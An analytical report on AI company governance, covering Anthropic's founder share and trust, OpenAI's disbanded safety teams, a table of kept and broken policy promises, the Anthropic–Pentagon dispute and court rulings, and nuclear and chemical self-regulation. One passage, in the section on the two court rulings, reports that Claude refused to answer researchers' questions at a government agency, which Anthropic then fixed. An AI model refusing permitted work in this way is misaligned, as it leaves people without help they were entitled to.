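The biggest change is the single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so while all seven remain, any four can decide a vote on those matters. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, so outside investors have less than the remaining 49.9%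 of the votes.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft in which Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic warned investors that giving the founders control could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also said the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or for shareholders to remove directors. The structure should protect the company fairly well from impatient investors, but it does nothing to protect the mission from the founders, several of whom also manage the company.

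The prospectus says that the directors in the trust's class will make up a majority of the board. This is true but leaves out a complication, which Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains. The trust elects three directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

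| Who chooses the director | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Shareholders | 3 | 3, with the founders holding most of the votes |

The trustees have no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei as head of the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so they would have to act through the board. Before the listing, they could have filled all four of their seats with directors who agreed with them and won by four votes to three. Now they can be sure of only three votes. If the fourth director supported Amodei, he would keep his job by the same margin, and the trustees couldn't replace that director without the committee's agreement.

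The fourth director could still side with the trust, and the founders can't fill the seat without a nomination from the trustees, so neither side controls the board alone. But the trust used to have a majority it could use by itself, and that majority now depends partly on the people it oversees. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's edition of a Wall Street Journal article, introduced the trust to investors as an opaque body that picks four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. That overstates the trust's power to act against the founders' wishes.

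The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees support them, thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which favours those with less to gain personally from a high share price. The need for their support is a real check on the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, however, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic has given its employees formal power of the kind OpenAI's staff exercised informally, and they might likewise side with the founders against the trust.

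The founders' special share will eventually lapse, along with the employees' votes. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks this will happen too late to matter for the most important decisions about AI. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its directors include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and one of its trustees is former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. People like these may be very good at noticing when a company is badly run, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

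There is no public record of the trust or its directors stopping or altering anything that Anthropic's management wanted. The company had to consult the trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it still dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change, objected without success, or obtained concessions in private. The costly steps that Anthropic is best known for, such as holding back Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms, are evidence about the founders rather than the trust, because management chose them.

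Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics. The trust would be tested only if the benefit were costly and the founders were unwilling to pay for it.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind tried and failed to get a structure of this kind. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal form closer to a non-profit's, so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety, but they answer to the company that sells the models.

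xAI had a protective structure and gave it up. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI made no announcement. It later became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose own stock listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times. Public benefit status had probably restrained xAI very little, since in practice only shareholders can sue to enforce it and Musk controlled the company. But he was able to remove it without the public finding out for more than a year, which shows how little protection the label gives on its own.

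### OpenAI's safety teams

A safety team usually has no legal power over a release, but it can test models, warn executives and give a board findings to act on. OpenAI has closed or merged several such teams since 2024.

OpenAI closed its superalignment team first, in May 2024, and moved the work into other research groups. The team had never received the computing power it was promised. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, now leads alignment research at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, said on leaving that neither was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. In February 2026 the company disbanded the small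 Mission Alignment team, which it had set up less than two years earlier to explain its mission to staff and the public. The team's leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the other members moved to different teams.

The preparedness team mattered more than these because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's safety framework depends on that judgement. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. By this account, the company called the change streamlining before a stock listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

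An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Despite the denial, both accounts have senior staff handling different dangers separately, and they disagree about whether those people still form a team. It matters more in practice whether anyone combines their findings. A model that is only moderately good at both cyberattacks and AI research might be more dangerous than it appears from either result alone, and specialists working separately could miss this. If Jain's office makes that combined assessment, OpenAI may have lost little apart from the team's name, but if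 nobody assesses the whole model, it has lost an important way to catch such dangers.

OpenAI's decision to restrict work on Astra, about a week after the reported break-up, is somewhat reassuring. Someone was evidently still doing the assessments, and executives were still acting on them. But Astra's danger was in a single category, cybersecurity, and it emerged in the weeks after a highly public break-in. Even a company with no overall view of its risks would probably have noticed it.

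Critics who blame competition predicted that safety staff would lose influence as models became more dangerous. The closures of safety teams fit that prediction, but they are a poor measure of influence. OpenAI might spread safety work across its product groups to weaken it, or because people who build a model can fix problems that a separate team can only report. A better measure would be how often safety staff objected to a release and what happened next, but no company publishes those figures.

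Other changes have gone in the opposite direction. According to KSL, Anthropic moved some of its product engineers to security and related work, and its board now has a committee on safety and risk. The engineers could do a great deal of useful work, but the executives who moved them can move them back. The committee is more likely to last, but there is no public sign yet of what it would do if the founders disagreed with it. The same is true of the trust that chose some of the board's members.

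## Promises that cost revenue

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to protect each company's mission from commercial pressure. That pressure is easiest to see when someone offers to pay a company for something it has said it won't do.

A company's promises bind it to very different degrees. A court can enforce a contract term, but a company can rewrite a published policy whenever it likes. An executive's remark in an interview commits the company to almost nothing, so going back on it may be embarrassing but isn't a breach.

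The ten cases below come from five areas where a restriction can cost money (military work, advertising, user data, adult content and foreign money). They deliberately include restrictions that companies kept, because reversals get more news coverage and cases drawn only from headlines would make companies look less reliable than they are. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the share of kept promises in it means little. What the companies gained and how they explained themselves are more informative.

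### Military customers

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. On 10 January the company published a new policy that still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI presented the new text as clearer and easier to read. The Intercept reported the omission two days later, and OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

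That is a reasonable argument for narrowing a blanket ban, which would also have excluded work on preventing suicide among veterans. But OpenAI made the argument only after a journalist noticed the change. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Google's promise was firmer, because it restricted what the company itself would build. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. That October, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles.

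On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They announced that Google had updated its principles but didn't say it had dropped the weapons pledge. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

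Meta was more open about changing its policy. Its licence for the Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 it announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It said that American open models should support national security and become the global standard. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, so the ban had evidently not prevented all military use. Meta gave Llama away, so it gained more influence than direct revenue, but in May 2025 it also agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

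According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report noted the growing military use of AI from companies that had once broadly prohibited it. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used records that The Intercept sued to obtain and described an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### What Anthropic refused

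Anthropic never opposed military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 their terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon used its model, so it depended on the Pentagon to honour the contract.

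In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

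Two days later, Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he objected that the word "lawful" permits too much, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

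The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

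This would be a serious problem if a commander had to phone a company during an attack, but Anthropic says its exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no role in operational decisions. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restrictions beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which accepted use for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and apologised for the memo after it leaked. How much the protections add depends on whether they forbid anything the law allows, the point on which Anthropic had refused to give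 way.

### What the refusal cost

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

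The agreement it had put at risk was worth at most $100 million a year, so most of the threatened loss came from the punishment rather than from losing the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic made that forecast in a lawsuit, and Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Anthropic says the exclusion has since cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the figure.

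The refusal also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and the dispute did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November.

The Pentagon took months to stop relying on Claude, and used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all classified work to other models by October. On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record.

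### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The law in Judge Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech. By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it.

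The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a hostile motive. The Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed an incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

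Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

The courts disagreed about why the government had acted, and its reason matters more for other companies' promises. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

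If the appeals court is right, the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its restriction, and a company could not avoid the same penalty by staying quiet. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies cannot honour safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

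Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until then, contractors that use Claude in defence work remain exposed, which gives them a further reason to choose another supplier.

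### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said at Harvard in May 2024 that he thought of advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI's business, but that he would accept it if nothing else could give everyone access to good services. This was a personal preference, and OpenAI had not committed to keeping ChatGPT free of advertisements.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States, and began in February. By August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company says advertising helps keep a free version available, which is close to the exception Altman had described. But it also calls advertising "one pillar" of a business that includes subscriptions and sales to companies, which doesn't sound like a last resort.

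ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so the advertisements earned less than a dollar a year per user. If serving a free user costs much more than that, advertising can't yet explain why OpenAI still offers free access. It may later, since OpenAI had extended the advertisements to 89 countries by October.

OpenAI has kept a narrower promise about where ads appear. Its Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans were still ad-free in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The cheaper Go plan carries ads, although it is also a paid plan.

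OpenAI also promises to label advertisements clearly. That promise hasn't changed, but the labels have become less prominent. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top to an ad with no box and a less obvious label at the side. OpenAI told the publication that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad", but nobody outside the company decides how obvious a label must be to meet that standard.

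### User data, adult content and foreign money

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it did not train its models on user data without explicit permission. In August 2025, it announced that it would train on conversations from its free and individual paid plans unless users opted out, and would keep participants' data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic said this would improve its models and help detect misuse. It notified users directly and excluded business customers, but the setting that allowed training was on by default. This usually yields far more data than asking users to opt in, because many people never change a setting.

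In contrast, OpenAI kept its restriction on erotica in ChatGPT despite announcing a plan to relax it. In an August 2025 interview, Altman cited the absence of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as a choice that had reduced the company's growth somewhat, though he did not promise to maintain it. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI then postponed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

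Anthropic changed its position on investment from the Gulf. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for some of its shares on national security grounds. In July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their capital. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September. Anthropic had never published a rule against Gulf investors, so this was more a reversal of attitude than a broken commitment.

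Anthropic was stricter about customers. It already refused to sell to China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Amodei says cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost "several hundred million dollars in revenue". He gave this figure while defending Anthropic's patriotism to the Pentagon, and no outsider has checked it.

### Which promises held

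In the table, a company changed a position "with notice" if its own announcement would have told a reader what it was giving up.

| Case | Earlier position | Type of statement | Later decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, military use | No military or warfare uses (until January 2024) | Published policy | Removed the ban, kept one on weapons | Changed without notice |
| Google, weapons | No AI for weapons (June 2018) | Published principles | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | Changed without notice |
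| Meta, military use | No military use of Llama (until November 2024) | Licence terms | Exception for American defence users | Changed with notice |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (since 2024) | Contract terms | Refused to remove the two limits | Kept |
| OpenAI, advertising | A last resort (May 2024) | Remark at a public event | Advertisements from February 2026 | Changed with notice |
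| OpenAI, paid plans | No advertisements on Plus, Pro or Enterprise (January 2026) | Public announcement | Still none in October 2026 | Kept |
| Anthropic, user data | No training without explicit permission (June 2024) | Public statement | Training unless users opt out, from 2025 | Changed with notice |
| OpenAI, adult content | No "sexbot" (August 2025) | Remark in an interview | Announced erotica, then shelved it by March 2026 | Kept |
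| Anthropic, Gulf money | No Saudi buyer for its shares (March 2024) | Reported decision | Sought Emirati and Qatari investment in 2025 | Changed without notice |
| Anthropic, Chinese customers | No sales to China (before September 2025) | Terms of service | Extended to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Kept |

The six changes favour the erosion view, because each gave the company access to money, customers or data that its earlier position had ruled out or discouraged. Only Anthropic tightened a restriction, in its rule on Chinese customers.

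These changes are harder to defend as corrections of unworkable promises. Google could tell whether it was building a weapon without relying on an ambiguous biology test, and it could keep refusing whatever its rivals did. It kept the pledge for more than six years. The companies may have sincerely changed their minds about military work, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine. But if they had a good reason, they could have stated the change plainly, and neither OpenAI nor Google did so at first.

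The enforcement view also explains the reversals well, since no regulator or court could have punished the companies for them. In 2018, Google's employees were the closest thing it had to an enforcer, but they had less influence by April 2024, when the company fired about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

That view does not easily explain the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic kept its two limits although nobody could have forced it to and the government was threatening to punish it for doing so. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic's own staff and customers might have punished it for giving in. But they probably could not have cost it several billion dollars.

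Even so, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions before it refused, and it removed its pause commitment in the same month. The two limits it kept were specific and easy to explain to the public, and they did not stop it from developing new models as fast as its rivals.

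## Nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering

The leading AI companies made their first joint pledges in July 2023, so their record on those pledges covers less than four years. Nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering have much longer records.

### How to compare industries fairly

Almost anyone can find an industry whose history supports what they already believe about AI, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every industry, which makes such selective comparison harder. The questions are what the industry promised and after what event, how the promise changed, how measured conduct changed, and who could punish a breach.

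Judging whether a promise changed companies' conduct requires comparing them with similar companies that did not make it, where such companies exist. Suppose a trade association's members promise to cut their pollution and then cut it by 40%, while similar companies outside the association cut theirs by 50%. The members can truthfully advertise a large improvement, but there is no sign that their promise caused it.

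Older promises have also had more chances to fail than newer ones, so it is fairer to compare industries at the same number of years after their first pledges. AI companies made theirs about three and a half years ago.

| Field | First joint pledge | About three and a half years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | December 1979 | Inspections under way; first big public test almost four years off |
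| Chemicals | October 1989 | Companies assess themselves; compulsory outside certification 12 years off |
| Genetic engineering | July 1974 | Federal rules 18 months old; first major loosening a year off |

These three cases are famous, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose 100 industries write their own safety rules and the rules work in 20 of them. If scholars write books about five successes and five failures, readers may think self-regulation works half the time. Famous cases are more useful for learning how self-regulation works than for estimating how likely it is to succeed in another industry.

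These industries also differ from AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the two fields differ, because working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative. Much of the literature she reviewed concerns weapons and treaties, but nuclear power stations are a closer comparison for an AI company's safety rules.

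### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and promised to meet a higher standard than the law required.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, and it spends roughly two weeks watching people work. It reports its findings to the utility's chief executive in person and grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities at a yearly meeting, so those with badly run plants are in the room when their peers see the results.

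The utilities also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each of them depended on the worst operator. Since 1975, federal law has also made reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any reactor, but it caps what they owe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could cause.

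### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The system's hardest early test was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to a chronology INPO later wrote, its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984. They told the company's two most senior executives that they were worried about supervision, standards and accountability, and INPO moved its next inspection earlier. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, cites a press report that INPO found further decline in December 1985.

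The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of operator mistakes and criticised the operators' "generally complacent attitude". The company still didn't solve the problem, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down both working reactors. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that the NRC had learned that month, and confirmed, that control-room operators had sometimes been asleep or had left the area unattended.

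The plant stayed shut for about two years. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the commission's history, but it made up at most half a per cent of the cost, and the rest came from losing permission to operate.

INPO's inspections had identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but its private pressure didn't work, at least while the plant was running and earning money. INPO had more influence after the shutdown, when it took its criticism of management to the company's directors. Rees credits this with forcing a change in the company's leadership. J. L. Everett was still chief executive when he signed the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) that February,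 but Joseph Paquette had replaced him by the time the NRC met to review progress towards a restart.

The NRC could close a plant, while INPO could apply peer pressure by telling directors, who found its judgment hard to dismiss, that their own executives were the problem. King and Lenox add that INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. The threat of such disclosure presumably makes INPO's private advice more persuasive.

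### Whether nuclear plants became safer

American nuclear plants became much more reliable. James Ellis, then president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, told a commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by then. An automatic shutdown happens when something goes wrong enough to trigger the reactor's protection system. Over the same period, plants' output rose from about 63% of their maximum to more than 91%.

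These figures come from the industry itself, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. No similar plants stayed outside INPO to compare with. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at once.

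Fewer shutdowns also don't rule out a rare disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had spotted it in years of inspections. According to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued.

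Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and a danger that could discredit all of them. AI companies' embedded evaluators are also a little like INPO's visiting inspectors. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. They describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest.

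The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. In the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most utilities were regulated monopolies that could often pass their costs on to customers and rarely lost customers to one another. They could let each other's engineers inspect their plants with little commercial risk, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. Shutting down a reactor also didn't give other utilities a technical advantage, but an AI company that stops training could lose its lead. Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company in most places doesn't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend.

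When the oil-spill commission considered a body similar to INPO for drilling companies, its co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Copying only INPO's inspections for AI would leave out the regulatory authority that finally closed Peach Bottom.

### Chemicals

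The chemical industry wrote its code under similar pressure but enforced it much less strictly. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association launched the code, called Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

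The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. These covered what companies should organise, without specifying the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's directors described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.

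King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They could do this because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

They then used each facility's size and type of product to estimate how much it would normally emit in a given year. If the estimate for a plant was 100 units and it emitted 130, it was dirtier than similar plants. They could therefore compare a large pesticide factory with a small paint factory without penalising the pesticide factory simply for what it made.

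Members started out dirtier than their peers, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But this was a weak test, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster.

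Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, but members did not. Responsible Care was meant to show that its members were more responsible, but King and Lenox suggest that it may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by directing public attention towards them.

### The studies of pollution and accidents

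The companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that King and Lenox couldn't measure. If companies joined because they were struggling to clean up, for example, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem and studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001.

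They looked for something that would make a company more likely to join but wouldn't directly change the pollution at a particular plant, such as the situation at the company's other plants. If Dow Chemical faced local pressure to clean up in New Jersey, joining would cost it little extra, and all its plants would then count as members. But that pressure wouldn't by itself make Dow cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there that went along with membership would be more likely to come from the programme.

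By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase only in some versions of the analysis, so the 15.9% figure is less reliable than the broader finding that membership did not reduce pollution, which King and Lenox also reached.

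By contrast, when the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied accidents, they estimated that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. Their paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, covered 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joined. According to the corrected model, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. That is possible, since members ran larger and more hazardous plants, but such a large gap makes the estimate doubtful. The result is statistically significant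 only at the loosest conventional threshold, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. A simpler method, which matches similar plants, puts the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Still, the programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An accident costs a company money in lawsuits, insurance and lost production, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, which probably helped. Cutting pollution often meant buying new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal anyway. The programme seems to have worked best where companies already had a reason to comply.

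### Adding outside certification

The association strengthened Responsible Care after this criticism. In 2002 it defended the programme by pointing to a new management system and outside checks on security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor. But the programme also became less open in one respect, because the industry abolished the association's public advisory panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to a former panel member in The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*.

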